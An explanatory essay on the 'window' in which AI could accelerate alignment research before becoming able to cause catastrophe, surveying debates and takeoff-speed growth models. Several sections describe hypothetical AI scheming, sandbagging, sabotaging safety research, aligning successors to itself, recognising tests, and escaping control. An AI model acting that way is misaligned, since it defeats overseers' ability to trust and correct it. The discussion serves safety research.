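# The window when AI is useful for alignment research but not yet catastrophically dangerous

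## The idea of a window for AI-assisted alignment research

The window for AI-assisted alignment research is a hoped-for period when the most capable AI systems can do much of the research that would make AI safe, and people can still keep those systems from causing a catastrophe. Many plans for building AI far beyond human ability depend on such a period, because their proponents do not expect human researchers to work out on their own how to make such AI safe. They want to build AI that is about as good at the research as people are, have it do a large amount of that research, and use the results to make its successors safe.

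### What alignment research involves

Alignment research is work on making AI systems pursue what their developers intend, and on checking that they do. The field exists because developers train modern AI systems instead of programming them line by line, and cannot fully predict the resulting behaviour. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an international expert review of the field, gives examples of two ways training goes wrong. Sometimes developers reward a goal that is a poor stand-in for the one they want. In one experiment, feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that the answers were correct, but no better at getting them right. Sometimes a system learns the wrong general lesson. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same spot, and when they moved the coin, the agent still went to the old spot.

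Some alignment researchers study the internal components of models to find where a worrying behaviour comes from. Others use AI systems to oversee other AI systems, or monitor the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. Much of the daily work is ordinary machine-learning engineering, but judging the results is harder. A researcher who wants a more capable model can train one, score it on a benchmark and try again, but nobody can safely test a possibly misaligned system by giving it the chance to do serious harm. Alignment researchers therefore measure substitutes, such as performance on honesty tests, and must decide how much the results prove. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, calls a task "crisp" if it has clear criteria for success and "fuzzy" if it does not, and argues that fuzzy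 tasks are especially common in alignment research.

People can also use a system they do not fully trust. According to *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), an aligned system remains controllable, but sufficient safety measures might also keep an unaligned one under control. These measures include security, monitoring, limits on access, and defences in wider society. If no such measures could work, there would be no window, because developers would have to solve alignment before AI could safely help with it. The same paper warns that what counts as sufficient depends on how capable the system is, and that researchers dispute whether any measures would be sufficient for a highly capable one.

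### Why human researchers may be too slow

In March 2022 Jan Leike, who then worked on alignment at OpenAI, wrote that talent was the main bottleneck in the field, which had more promising projects than people to pursue them. In *Alignment MVP*, he proposed aiming for a "minimal viable product", an AI system aligned well enough to speed up research on aligning more capable systems. It would not have to be smarter than the best human experts, because machines work faster than people and can try many things in parallel, and because judging an idea is often easier than coming up with one. If it worked, an organisation could make more progress on alignment by buying more computing power. Leike also noted that such a system might speed up AI progress in general more than it speeds up alignment.

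OpenAI took up the plan in July 2023 with its Superalignment team, which Leike led with Ilya Sutskever. The team gave itself four years to solve the alignment of superintelligent AI by building a trustworthy, human-level automated researcher. Leike discussed this deadline in the AXRP podcast episode *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023).

The shortage of people becomes more serious once AI systems do AI research. Capability research would then speed up with each better model, while alignment research that still depended on human labour would not. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research* (2025), calls that combination "a recipe for disaster". He allows for exceptions if the problem needs only a small amount of work, or if developers practise capability restraint, deliberately slowing or halting gains in capability, for long enough that people can keep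 up. He doubts that anyone will manage large amounts of restraint. His later essay *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* adds that time matters even when AI does most or all of the alignment work.

### Two feedback loops

Carlsmith's March 2025 essay *AI for AI safety* describes two feedback loops that underlie this idea. In the capability loop, AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems, which then do that research better. This is usually called recursive self-improvement. In the safety loop, people apply AI systems that they can safely use to safety work. The results let them safely use more capable systems, which then do better safety work.

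The loops act on two quantities that Carlsmith defined in an earlier essay in the series. A developer's "capability frontier" is the most powerful AI it has developed or deployed. Its "safety range" runs up to the most powerful AI it can develop and deploy safely. The aim is to keep the frontier inside the range, either by widening the range fast enough or by holding the frontier back. AI labour could help with both by doing alignment research, improving forecasts of risk, or helping rival states verify an agreement to slow down. Carlsmith notes in a footnote, however, that if people hold capability still, the safety loop also partly stalls, because it no longer gets better AI to work with.

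Bowkis and colleagues sketch how the safety loop might run inside a research programme. Number the successive AI systems 0, 1, 2 and so on. Many copies of Agent N, together with human researchers, study how to align Agent N+1. They finish with an estimate of one probability:

P(Agent N+1 is not scheming | evidence)

Scheming here means that an AI pursues its aims while hiding them from its developers. If the estimate is good enough, the developer deploys Agent N+1, which joins the work on Agent N+2. The chain fails if Agent 0 is already scheming. The steps must also be small enough for each system to align the next. Even then, Bowkis and colleagues think the programme could go badly wrong, because fuzzy research can contain undetected errors without any AI sabotage.

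The safety loop may not be able to keep pace. *Thoughts on the OpenAI alignment plan*, a critique of Leike's proposal, draws on the researcher Nate Soares's point that some necessary alignment research may be very hard to speed up in calendar time, even if AI speeds up the rest. By January 2026, Leike had moved to Anthropic and thought that recursive self-improvement had begun, but he wrote in *Alignment is not solved* that he was more optimistic about alignment than he had ever been. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (March 2026) is less optimistic about similar trends. It argues that models become better aligned as they become more capable, but not by enough to match the higher stakes.

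### The sweet spot and its edges

Carlsmith's term for the window is the "AI for AI safety sweet spot". He defines it as a zone of capability development that meets two conditions:

1. Frontier AI systems, the most capable yet built, are able to radically improve safety work, if the people in charge succeed in eliciting those abilities.
2. Disempowering humanity is not an option for these systems, given the countermeasures.

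The second condition is that no attempt by the AI to take power would have a non-trivial chance of success, whatever the AI's motives. The blogger Scott Alexander set a stricter condition in *Links For February 2026* (2026), where he described a "golden middle" of AI systems simple enough to align fully and smart enough to do useful research. Carlsmith's version also lets people use AI that they have contained but not aligned.

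The window opens at the capability level where AI begins to speed up alignment research substantially, and it closes at the level where AI could cause a catastrophe despite the countermeasures in place. Carlsmith's sweet spot has slightly different boundaries. It covers every use of AI labour that helps with safety, not just alignment research. Its upper limit concerns AI that takes power for itself, whereas the upper limit here also accounts for people who misuse AI, for example to make a biological weapon. If misuse becomes unmanageable first, the window closes earlier than his definition implies.

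Both edges of the window depend on what AI systems are able to do. Getting them to do it is a separate problem, known as elicitation. A developer could spend a year inside the window and get little useful alignment research from its AI systems, because it could not tell good research from research that merely looked good.

The upper edge of the window can move. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists three things that loss of control over an AI system would require: sufficient capability, a propensity to use that capability harmfully, and a deployment environment that provides the opportunity. Developers can change the environment without changing the model. An AI system with access to cloud computing has chances to copy itself that a customer-service chatbot lacks, so a model that is manageable in one setting may not be in another. Better security raises the upper edge, and AI labour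 can provide some of that security. Carlsmith suggests that AI might radically improve baseline cybersecurity if it could help prove enough of the world's software secure. The edge can also fall, because safeguards take time and money and, according to the *Safety Report*, competition is likely to push some developers to cut back on them.

The lower edge is also blurred because safety work consists of many tasks, and AI will not become good at all of them at once. Carlsmith notes that helping rivals coordinate might require less capable AI than alignment research does. Within alignment research, he expects AI to take over experimental work, where results can show that an idea is wrong, more readily than conceptual work, where the main check is people thinking hard about the argument.

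Anthropic's experience fits that expectation. Leike reported in January 2026 that Claude was writing almost all of the alignment team's research code and doing most of the reading of transcripts. He also wrote that the team had made little progress on hard fuzzy tasks despite much effort in 2025. In an informal poll around November 2025, the company's alignment managers said they would give up 10 to 25% of their staff to keep their AI assistants and coding tools. That is a real gain but not a transformative one, and models have improved considerably since. Whether a gain of that size reaches the lower edge of the window depends on how strictly one interprets "substantially" in its definition.

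### The single scale of capability

Describing the window as having edges assumes that AI capability advances along a single scale. In a comment on Carlsmith's essay, the alignment researcher John Wentworth called this "obviously an oversimplification", but a reasonable one for a toy model. He had stronger doubts about the safety range. He argued that the most capable AI a company could deploy safely if it did everything right may be far beyond what the same company would deploy safely in practice, given its failures of coordination. He added that each developer has its own frontier and its own range, and that humanity's survival depends on all of them.

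Carlsmith replied that he had tried more complicated schemes and decided against them, and that his earlier essay had already named several of these complications. One of its footnotes calls capability "extremely multi-dimensional" and recasts the aim as staying out of unsafe regions of capability space. His defence is fair, since a toy model has to leave things out, but two of the omissions matter a great deal here. First, if a model can be strong at research without being equally strong at dangerous tasks, the window depends on its capability profile, meaning its pattern of strengths and weaknesses, and developers might be able to widen the window by shaping that profile. Second, one careful company staying inside its own window does not keep the world safe if a less careful rival has left it. By 2026 Carlsmith himself was warning against relying too much on a one-dimensional notion of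 capability, because narrower or less agentic systems might provide many of the same benefits with less danger.

### Beyond the upper edge

Carlsmith calls the stage past the sweet spot the "spicy zone". AI systems in this zone are in a position to disempower humanity, and people rely on them to choose not to. Safety therefore has to depend on the AI's motivations, whereas in the sweet spot it can depend on limiting what the AI is able to do, which Carlsmith calls "option control".

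AI-assisted alignment research can continue past that point if researchers have made enough progress on shaping AI systems' motives and keep making it as capability rises. The danger grows by degrees, as AI systems gain more and easier routes to power and as fewer of them would have to act together to take it. Carlsmith doubts that countermeasures alone could contain superintelligent agents, so anyone who means to build such agents will eventually have to leave the window, and the purpose of the time inside it is to learn enough about motives to do so safely.

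This is also why he sees the window as a natural time to slow down. Pausing before it opens would mostly give human researchers more time, while pausing after it closes would mean working with AI that could already take over. He does not think the argument is decisive, since earlier restraint might build the habits and institutions that later restraint needs. He also concedes that people have good reason to distrust a developer that races toward dangerous AI while promising to slow down at the last moment.

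### Slow and fast takeoff

How long the window lasts depends on the speed of progress as well as on the distance between the edges. Takeoff is the passage from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond human ability. A slow takeoff lasts years, a fast one months or less. Suppose, with the simplification that Wentworth allowed, that capability does lie on one scale. Let L be the lower edge, U the upper edge when the window opens, r the rate at which frontier capability rises, and u the rate at which better countermeasures raise the upper edge. As long as r is greater than u, the window lasts for

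T = (U − L) / (r − u).

With fixed countermeasures, a gap that takes three years to cross at one pace takes less than four months at ten times that pace. If countermeasures improve as fast as capability does, the window stays open. The formula shows why the same gap in capability could give researchers ample time or almost none, though nobody has measured these quantities and formal models of takeoff treat the rate of progress more carefully. *Should we pace AI self improvement* (2026) warns that if AI takes over AI research, jumps as large as the one in hacking skill that came with Anthropic's model Claude Mythos might happen every week, or even every day.

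Carlsmith does not claim that the window will be there when developers need it. AI might become able to disempower humanity before it can help much with safety, as some critics of the approach expect. AI capabilities might advance through the window too quickly for anyone to benefit. Developers might also fail to get alignment research from the AI, or put too little money and computing power into it. Four questions therefore need evidence: whether the window exists, when it opens and closes, how long it lasts, and whether developers will use it for alignment research while it is open.

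## Arguments over whether useful AI comes before dangerous AI

The window exists only if its lower edge, L, is below its upper edge, U. Carlsmith's *AI for AI safety* uses the term "no sweet spot view" for the position that L is not below U. Both sides have argued mostly without data, by comparing what an AI would need to do alignment research with what it would need to take power.

### Smart enough to help, too weak to rebel

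The essay series *Against Muddling Through* argues that there is no such window. It considers an AI that outdoes the best human experts at AI research, safety research and philosophy. Such an AI might already be able to take over the world, given how fast models run and how many copies a company can make. It would also come to understand its own motives. An AI that can sensibly reconcile the conflicts and trade-offs in human instructions can probably examine its own drives in the same way, and alignment research would have it spend the equivalent of years thinking about what AI systems want. If its developers had aligned it imperfectly, it would very likely find out, and it would be able to act on what it found. Perhaps some weaker AI could help without being dangerous, but the author thinks that companies racing for capability would not stop at that level. The author puts about 70% on the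 argument's most important premise, that enough thinking power to solve alignment is also enough to defeat humanity.

The imagined AI came from Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, who replied in the comments. He conceded that if people hand all safety work to a misaligned AI, it can take over, almost by definition. But he thought less capable systems could do plenty of useful work short of that while people kept them under control. He also asked why the AI would have bad motives to discover. He thought it reasonably likely that AI systems at this level would not scheme by default, though they would be more likely to scheme than weaker systems.

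His point about partial help matters most here, because the window requires AI to do substantial alignment research, not to solve the whole problem. Whether partial help can accumulate into a solution depends on the problem. One commenter compared it to an excavation. If the ground is sand all the way down, many moderately able AIs can keep digging, but if there is bedrock underneath, more of the same digging will not get through it.

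Critics also argue that AI will pass through the human range too quickly for anyone to use it there. *The Problem*, which sets out the views of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), cites the board game Go, where within a year AI went from never beating the weakest human professionals to never losing to the strongest. But a reader of Evan Hubinger's essay *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025) pointed out that chess programs took several decades to climb from novice to superhuman strength, gaining about 400 rating points a decade while hardware improved exponentially. The history of games therefore supports either expectation. Research also requires many skills, and AI may pass the human level in some of them years before others.

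Carlsmith argues for the opposite order. He expects any AI capable of causing a loss of control to be capable of alignment research at the level of top human experts, partly because a rogue AI would eventually have to align its own successors. If he is right, useful AI comes no later than dangerous AI, but the two could still arrive together, as the no-window view predicts. One commenter doubted Carlsmith's claim, suggesting that a million fast-thinking AIs with Stalin's talents would be better at seizing control than at alignment research. Carlsmith conceded that there might be a range of capability where this is true, though it was not his main concern.

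### Whether alignment has to come first

*The Compendium* (Leahy, Alfour and colleagues, 2024) says that plans to use AI for alignment contain an "ordering error", because developers must achieve alignment before they can safely and effectively use AI for this work. A plan that starts with AI's help therefore assumes the result it is meant to produce. At some point in such plans, "alignment gets implicitly solved", without anyone proposing how. This objection matters in practice because AI companies have effectively admitted that they will have to hand safety work to AI once it can improve itself, according to Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?* (2026).

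The obvious reply is that aligning a human-level researcher is easier than aligning a superintelligence. Carlsmith observes that it cannot be harder, since an aligned superintelligence would itself be a safe automated researcher. There may also be cases where people can align the researcher on their own but need its help to align a superintelligence. Greenblatt adds that the AI has to robustly pursue the aims people give it, including on open-ended work that they cannot easily check, but does not have to share human values completely.

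None of this shows how much smaller the first job is. Carlsmith admits that it might contain nearly all of the difficulty, but he doubts it because he expects superintelligence to bring its own problems. *Against Muddling Through* argues that the difficulty is the same at every capability level, since nobody knows how to engineer a specific goal into a trained system. On that view, an AI can be weak enough to control, but its weakness doesn't make it any easier to align. The ordering objection then holds against any plan that needs to trust the AI, but has less force against a plan that only contains it.

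According to a summary of their views from early 2024, which Carlsmith quotes, MIRI's leaders Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares took a more radical position. They thought humanity should enhance human intelligence before attempting technical alignment, for instance by uploading human minds to computers, and leave alignment to the smarter people who result. The attraction is that enhanced people might have human values from the start, whereas developers would have to instil them in an AI.

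Carlsmith supports careful work on enhancement but worries about the time it needs. Biological enhancement would be slow to develop, and the enhanced researchers would still think at biological speed. The only fast and scalable version he knows of is whole brain emulation, a working computer copy of a human brain. Even that would probably require developers to hold AI back for a significant time. They might use AI to speed up the neuroscience, but then MIRI's alternative would also need a period when AI is useful and not yet catastrophically dangerous. Neuroscience would, however, give an AI less reason than alignment research to think about human psychology or computer security.

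### Research without freedom to act

The best argument for a window is that an AI can do research without much of what it would need to take over. To take over, it would have to get out of its developer's computers, acquire resources, avoid detection and overcome resistance. An AI doing research can read papers, write code, run experiments and report the results without leaving a closed system. It may not even need long-term goals or much knowledge of its surroundings, because, as Carlsmith suggests, developers could give it limited tasks with near-term targets. Developers can then block most routes to power and still get most of the research. These countermeasures raise the window's upper edge, U, and leave its lower edge, L, roughly where it was.

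Carlsmith groups the main doubts about using AI for safety into three objections, two of which bear directly on this argument. One, which he calls "dangerous rogue options", is that an AI with enough ability and access to help would also be able to disempower humanity, so developers would already need it to be substantially aligned. This is a version of the no-window view, and the natural response is to restrict the AI's access.

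The other is "differential sabotage". An AI that wants power has a reason to do capability research honestly and spoil safety research, since successful safety research would frustrate its plans. It could also "sandbag", or deliberately do worse work than it can. Confining the AI to secure computers doesn't prevent this, because the developers still want to take out the research it produces and use it.

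Hubinger, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, considers such sabotage the main reason that developers might get only one chance. He agrees that a single new model is unlikely to seize power directly. But developers will probably use that model to design its successor, and if it aligns the successor to itself, the more capable successor can take over instead. This is a serious problem for the usual definition of the upper edge, because an AI that could never escape or win a fight might still cause a catastrophe later through flawed alignment research.

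The researcher Adrià Garriga-Alonso expected that if a model sabotaged alignment research, the sabotage would show up in its written reasoning or in probes of its internal activity. Hubinger was less sure about the written reasoning, because spoiling an experiment may be as simple as flipping the sign of a result. Another commenter replied that if developers cross-check results and plant fake opportunities for sabotage, a model has to reason at length to avoid getting caught, and monitors can look for that reasoning.

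Carlsmith thinks developers might get safe research even from a scheming AI, if they can verify the work, prevent sandbagging and block the AI's other ways of causing harm, including any that the research creates. He calls the idea scary and says the first response should be to look for a different plan. Hubinger likewise treats control as a second layer of defence, which can lengthen the period in which AI does useful alignment work.

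### How well people can check the work

Carlsmith's remaining objection, "evaluation failures", applies even to an AI with no hidden aims. People may be unable to get good research from a capable system because they cannot tell whether the research is good. The AI might learn to appeal to its reviewers' biases or cheat on their tests, or it might produce work they don't know how to judge. The problem is more serious for some kinds of research than others, and Carlsmith ranks them by how people check the work.

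Work with a clear metric is easiest. He calls it "number-go-up" research, and his standard example is reducing a model's error in predicting internet text. Some alignment work fits this description, such as reducing how often a model cheats on tasks.

Ordinary empirical science is harder to evaluate, because reviewers must judge whether an experiment was well designed and what its result means. Still, scientists have a good record of settling such questions through further experiments, with help from mathematics. Carlsmith puts a lot of alignment research in this category, including the discovery that training a model to write insecure code can make it misaligned much more broadly. Alignment researchers have some advantages over biologists, since they can inspect and alter a model freely and repeat experiments at computer speed.

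Conceptual work is the hardest, because people can't settle questions with an experiment or proof. Carlsmith compares it to philosophy and futurism, where disagreements last for generations. In alignment, it includes defining what an agent is, working out how an untested approach might fail, and combining scattered evidence into a case that a system is safe. Carlsmith classifies work by how people can check it, so he counts relativity as ordinary science because physicists could test its predictions, even though it was a huge conceptual advance.

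A commenter objected that this makes ordinary science look too easy, and gave the example of two published figures for how long the brain takes to reabsorb certain neurotransmitters, about one millisecond and about ten. Both measurements may be repeatable. The commenter attributed the discrepancy to a mistaken assumption behind one of them, which repeating the experiment would never reveal. Carlsmith answered that once a person or an AI proposes that explanation, scientists can test it. That is true, but, as the commenter replied, people can verify a flaw that an AI points out but not its assurance that nothing is missing, and a safety case depends on such assurances.

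Carlsmith hopes developers can first automate empirical alignment research, which is easier, and then use it to find better ways of checking conceptual research. For example, they could keep recent results in string theory out of a model's training data and see whether physicists from other fields can recover them with the model's help. They could also plant subtle errors in philosophical arguments and see which methods of AI assistance help people find them. He doubts that this stage needs big conceptual breakthroughs, just as automating physics would not require a breakthrough in physics.

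Bowkis and colleagues are less hopeful, partly because of how errors accumulate. AI agents could produce much more evidence than human researchers do, but hidden correlations could make many of the results look more independent than they are. Later work exposes such mistakes in most fields, but in alignment an overly optimistic safety assessment could lead a company to deploy a misaligned AI before anyone finds the error.

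The volume of automated research is itself a problem. In *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks*, Lermen (2026) estimates that 10,000 AI researchers, each producing 1,000 tokens (word fragments) a second, would write about 10¹² tokens a day. A thousand people reading full time would read about 10⁸ words a day. Human reviewers would therefore have to trust AI summaries. The research could still be useful, since nobody needs to read every failed attempt, but most of the checking would have to be automated too.

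### Why capability research may speed up first

Capability researchers have better metrics than alignment researchers. Lermen cites SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems released in 2024. The best public model scored about 20% at release, and several had passed 85% by early 2026. An automated researcher can optimise for a score like that. Honesty and willingness to accept correction are harder to define, and a model that recognises a test can behave well just for the test. When Anthropic probed the internal activity of its model Claude Mythos Preview, it found signs in 29% of transcripts that the model recognised it was being tested, although the model mentioned this in only about 1%.

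There are also reasons to think useful AI could come first. Carlsmith notes that alignment experiments often need less computing power than capability experiments. Companies also have commercial reasons to learn how to check work whose quality is hard to measure, because they want AI to do biology and devise business strategy. But they might learn this only after AI has already driven most of the gains in capability.

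Suppose instead that the same skill serves both kinds of research, as seems likely for much of the coding and experimental work. Let s be the share of research effort that goes to safety, and let AI multiply the output of safety research by a and that of capability research by c. If every unit of capability research requires k units of safety research to keep the results safe, safety keeps up when

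s·a / ((1 − s)·c) ≥ k.

When AI speeds up safety and capability research equally, a equals c and the two cancel. If k is one quarter, a developer must then spend at least 20% of its effort on safety, the same as without AI. If AI multiplies capability research by ten but safety research only by two, the minimum rises to about 56%. A general-purpose research AI therefore does not by itself improve the balance, and it leaves less time for anything that still moves at human speed, such as careful review or legislation. To benefit, developers have to direct more of the AI labour to safety or hold capability back.

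Greenblatt describes a hypothetical company that spends 5% of its resources on reducing the risk of an AI takeover. When AI speeds up alignment and capability research equally, that is enough only if k is no more than 1/19. He suspects that a shortage of computing power may slow capability research more than alignment research, which would help. *Against Muddling Through* argues in reply that alignment research would need an advantage of several orders of magnitude.

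In reality, k would change as AI became more capable. The researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt describes this with a "safety tax", the investment in safety that a developer must make to avoid disaster. He thinks the tax is low for the first human-level systems, peaks when AI is mildly to moderately superintelligent, and then falls. An AI about as good as people at research and planning would struggle to build its own power base or a secret rival to the leading laboratories. It might try to steer a laboratory from within, but the staff could watch for that. By the time AI is strongly superintelligent, its predecessors will have worked out much of the theory and practice of alignment.

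Cotton-Barratt argues that the middle period is the dangerous one because automation is likely to be most uneven then. AI may be superhuman at some kinds of research and still poor at others, and it is more likely to be ahead in capability research, which has clean metrics. He admits that unevenness could also favour safety, and says he is not very confident in the overall picture. One reader questioned his optimism about the later period, giving only a 30 or 40% chance that superintelligence would by default be good enough at philosophy to avoid an existential catastrophe. Cotton-Barratt answered that alignment requires only the more modest ability to reason well about questions that have factual answers but that nobody can test yet. He expects AI to acquire this ability because it is useful for many other tasks.

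If he is right, there is a window before the hardest part. But his argument leaves out misuse, which could close the window early. It also implies that alignment work done during the window has to address problems that arise after it closes.

### Whether the results transfer to stronger models

During the window, researchers can experiment only on models that cannot yet cause a catastrophe, but they need the results to hold for models that can. Yudkowsky wrote in *AGI Ruin* (2022) that "failing on the first really dangerous try is fatal". In *Giving AIs safe motivations*, Carlsmith calls this the problem of "generalization without room for mistakes", because nobody can safely test whether an AI would turn down a real opportunity to take over.

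It may still be possible to predict how stronger models will behave without a direct test. Carlsmith points out that someone who knows Bob well can be confident, before ever handing him a knife, that he will not stab them. To show that alignment results will fail to transfer to stronger models, critics need a reason to expect those models to behave differently.

Hubinger considers current models quite well aligned, but thinks this is weak evidence about future ones because developers have not yet met the hard parts of the problem. He argues that people can still understand what models do by reading transcripts, and that models that behaved badly have usually done so obviously, often stating their bad intentions in their reasoning. Developers have also done little training on long tasks in the real world, such as running a business for profit, where acquiring resources and influence helps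 a model succeed. Early in 2024 he gave such training a 20 to 25% chance of leading to catastrophe, the highest of the three routes to misalignment he considered, and in 2025 it still worried him most. By then he had cut his estimate for another route, in which training a model to predict text produces a misaligned agent by itself, from 5–10% to 1–5%.

Leike wrote in *Alignment is not solved* that once people can no longer follow what models are doing, improving the models would be like working towards a higher score on a test "that you can't look at and don't fully trust".

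Garriga-Alonso thinks the results do not have to transfer far if each model helps people align the next, as in the chain that Bowkis and colleagues describe. Each new model is only slightly more capable than its overseer, and for most of its training it is less capable. The chain has to start with a model that is sufficiently aligned, and he believes Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus already is. A sceptic in the same discussion estimated that Claude 3 Opus was at most a millionth of the way to wanting what people would want on reflection.

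Hubinger argued that the steps between successive models also keep getting bigger, because capability grows exponentially. A commenter who had worked on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks, replied that the index rises in a straight line. Hubinger pointed to the length of tasks that AI can complete, which has grown exponentially. The commenter thought that even this was compatible with a constant gap. If the new model has a 50% chance of completing a task twice as long as the old model can manage, the old model could attempt the task in two halves, with a 50% chance at each, and succeed a quarter of the time. The ratio between their success rates would be the same at every doubling. Hubinger answered that not every task can be split in half, and that overseeing a smarter system may be a task that can't.

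The chain depends on whether a weaker overseer can catch a stronger model's mistakes. Garriga-Alonso cited an experiment in which non-experts with an AI assistant outperformed both the assistant and people working alone. This is weak support for his case, because researchers who followed it up think the pairing worked because people and AI knew different things. On a reading test, for example, the people were better readers than the AI of 2022. That advantage disappears when the AI is better at everything. In a more encouraging 2026 result, Anthropic's AI agents found a method of reducing deception in one model that still worked on a model 4.5 times larger. But overseers may still be able to understand the larger model, so this only shows that the method transfers across a modest gap between models, within the range that people can check.

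Researchers can try to lengthen that reach. Hubinger recommends building models with known, deliberately hidden flaws and testing whether alignment methods find them. He also hopes that tools for inspecting a model's internal workings will help, since a more capable model may get better at pretending to be aligned without getting better at avoiding thoughts about the pretense. He wants AI to do most of this research eventually, but he does not want researchers to wait for that. Aligning the automated researcher may require solving some of the hard parts of alignment, and people who have not worked on those parts will have trouble judging its answers.

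### What argument alone can settle

Argument alone can establish that a window is possible, because being good at research does not entail having the means to take power. It can also establish that confining an AI is not enough to prevent harm, because its research can do harm after leaving the system. Whether the window is wide enough to matter is an empirical question that depends on which skills AI acquires first, whether capable models scheme, how much sabotage and honest error reviewers catch, and how far alignment methods carry over from one model to the next. A model that did expert-level alignment research while failing badly at hacking and deception would be strong evidence against the no-window view, and one that showed all three abilities at once would be evidence for it.

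## Models of takeoff speed and the length of the window

Even if useful AI comes before dangerous AI, developers may have very little time between the two. The length of the window equals the capability gap between them divided by the speed of progress only if that speed is constant. It probably won't be, because companies will use the AI systems inside the window for capability research as well as alignment research. Researchers use models of takeoff to estimate how this will change the speed of progress.

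### A growth model of software progress

Most of these models borrow an equation from the economics of innovation, where Chad Jones used it in the 1990s to describe how research produces new ideas:

dS/dt = S^(1−β) L^λ

S is the level of AI software, which one can think of as the amount of useful research that AI can do on a fixed stock of chips. dS/dt is the rate at which the software improves, and L is the amount of research labour. The exponent λ, which lies between 0 and 1, describes how well researchers work in parallel. At λ = 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast, and at lower values they partly duplicate each other's work. The exponent β describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β were zero, a fixed group of researchers would improve the software by the same percentage every year, but with a positive β, that percentage shrinks as the software gets better.

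As long as people do the research, L grows only as fast as companies can hire. Once AI does all of it, better software also means more research labour from the same chips, so L becomes proportional to S. The percentage growth rate of S is then proportional to S^(λ−β), which rises over time if λ is greater than β and falls if it is smaller. Researchers usually express this as a ratio, r = λ/β. (L and r here are unrelated to the lower edge and the rate of progress in the simpler formula for the window's length.) Each doubling of S takes

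2^(λ(1/r − 1))

times as long as the one before. When r is above 1 this factor is less than 1, so the doublings keep getting shorter.

Roughly, r is the number of times software doubles when the total research ever done doubles. If r is 2, doubling that total doubles the software twice, which makes the automated workforce four times as productive. The next doubling then comes sooner, even though it takes more research. If r is below 1, each round of progress raises productivity by less than the next round requires, and growth slows down. Researchers use the term "software intelligence explosion" for progress that keeps accelerating without additional hardware.

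### A window of four doublings

Suppose that λ is 1 and that S has to double four times to get from the lower edge of the window to the upper edge. With r = 2, each doubling takes about 71% as long as the last. With r = 0.7, each takes about 35% longer. The window then lasts for this many months:

| Length of first doubling | r = 0.7 | r = 1 | r = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 79 | 48 | 31 |
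| 3 months | 20 | 12 | 8 |
| 1 month | 6.6 | 4 | 2.6 |

Much of the debate about takeoff concerns whether r is above 1, which determines whether there is an explosion. For a gap of this size, the starting speed affects the length of the window at least as much as r does. Cutting the first doubling time from 12 months to 3 shortens the window by a factor of four, while raising r from 0.7 to 2 shortens it by a factor of about 2.6.

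The value of r matters more over a longer distance. If the first doubling takes 12 months, ten doublings would take over 50 years at r = 0.7 and a little over three years at r = 2. At r = 2, the last six doublings together take nine months. A developer who raises the upper edge through better security therefore gains little time if progress is already accelerating, unless something also slows it.

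The lower rows of the table are more realistic. In *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025), Eth and Davidson guessed that AI software was already doubling about four times a year, counting both efficiency and new capabilities. For the period after full automation, they illustrated their model with a first doubling of one month. In another of their examples, the first doubling takes three days and r is 0.9, so progress slows from the start, but four doublings would still take only about two weeks.

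The choice of four doublings is arbitrary. Nobody has measured how many doublings separate the start of the window from its end, and each doubling of research output per chip does not add a fixed amount of danger. The equation with L proportional to S applies only once AI does all the research. The window can open before then, so part of it may pass more slowly, while humans still do some of the research. The window could also last longer if each new generation of models takes months to train. Eth and Davidson count training time as one of two main obstacles to an explosion, although they expect more efficient algorithms to shorten training runs.

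### Estimates of r

Researchers can estimate r before AI automates anything, because human research also has returns. Eth and Davidson divide the number of times software efficiency doubled in a field by the number of times cumulative research effort doubled over the same period. Their best data come from the research group Epoch AI, which studied image recognition between 2012 and 2022 and measured research effort by counting how many people wrote relevant papers. Epoch's median estimate of r was 1.4, with a 5th to 95th percentile range of 0.8 to 2.4. Central estimates for other fields ranged from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems.

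Eth and Davidson also made a cruder estimate for algorithms in general. The median algorithm improved by 28% a year on large problems, while measures of the number of programmers grew by about 7%, which suggests an r of 4. They advised taking that figure with "an especially large grain of salt". They then argued that the true r for AI could be up to twice as high as the field estimates, because improvements made after the main training run multiply the gains, and perhaps twice as high again because efficiency data don't capture new capabilities. Their overall best guess was an r of about 1 to 4.

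The upward adjustments are reasonable, but they are judgements rather than measurements, and the guess depends heavily on them. Without them, the image-recognition data are consistent with an r above or below 1. Those data also concern the compute needed to train a model, while the feedback loop depends on the compute needed to run one.

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, objects to measuring research labour as a single quantity. If enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one, then some number of first-year computer science students could do better AI research than the person who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli, who works at the research institute GovAI, therefore separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, from efficiency, the amount of research it does per unit of computing power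 on those tasks. Each has its own version of r:

efficiency returns = λη/β

capability returns = λμ/((1 − σ)β)

Here η measures how fast efficiency improves as AI technology advances, μ measures how fast the share of tasks that only humans can do shrinks, and σ measures how easily progress on one task makes up for a lack of progress on another. An explosion requires both returns to exceed 1, because the tasks AI cannot do limit overall progress if only efficiency improves, and the same computing power must be spread over a growing number of tasks if only capability improves.

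Tadepalli estimates capability returns from the length of tasks that AI can complete, measured by how long they take a skilled person. According to METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, that length has doubled every four to seven months. The resulting estimate for capability returns is 3.45, with a 95% interval from 0.60 to 8.22. The estimate for efficiency returns is 1.07, with an interval from 0.45 to 2.52. Explosions occur in 49% of the simulations. The rate of efficiency progress, on which published estimates differ by a factor of ten, accounts for 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, more than all the other inputs combined. An explosion occurs in 85% of the fifth of simulations with the fastest efficiency progress and in none of the fifth with the slowest.

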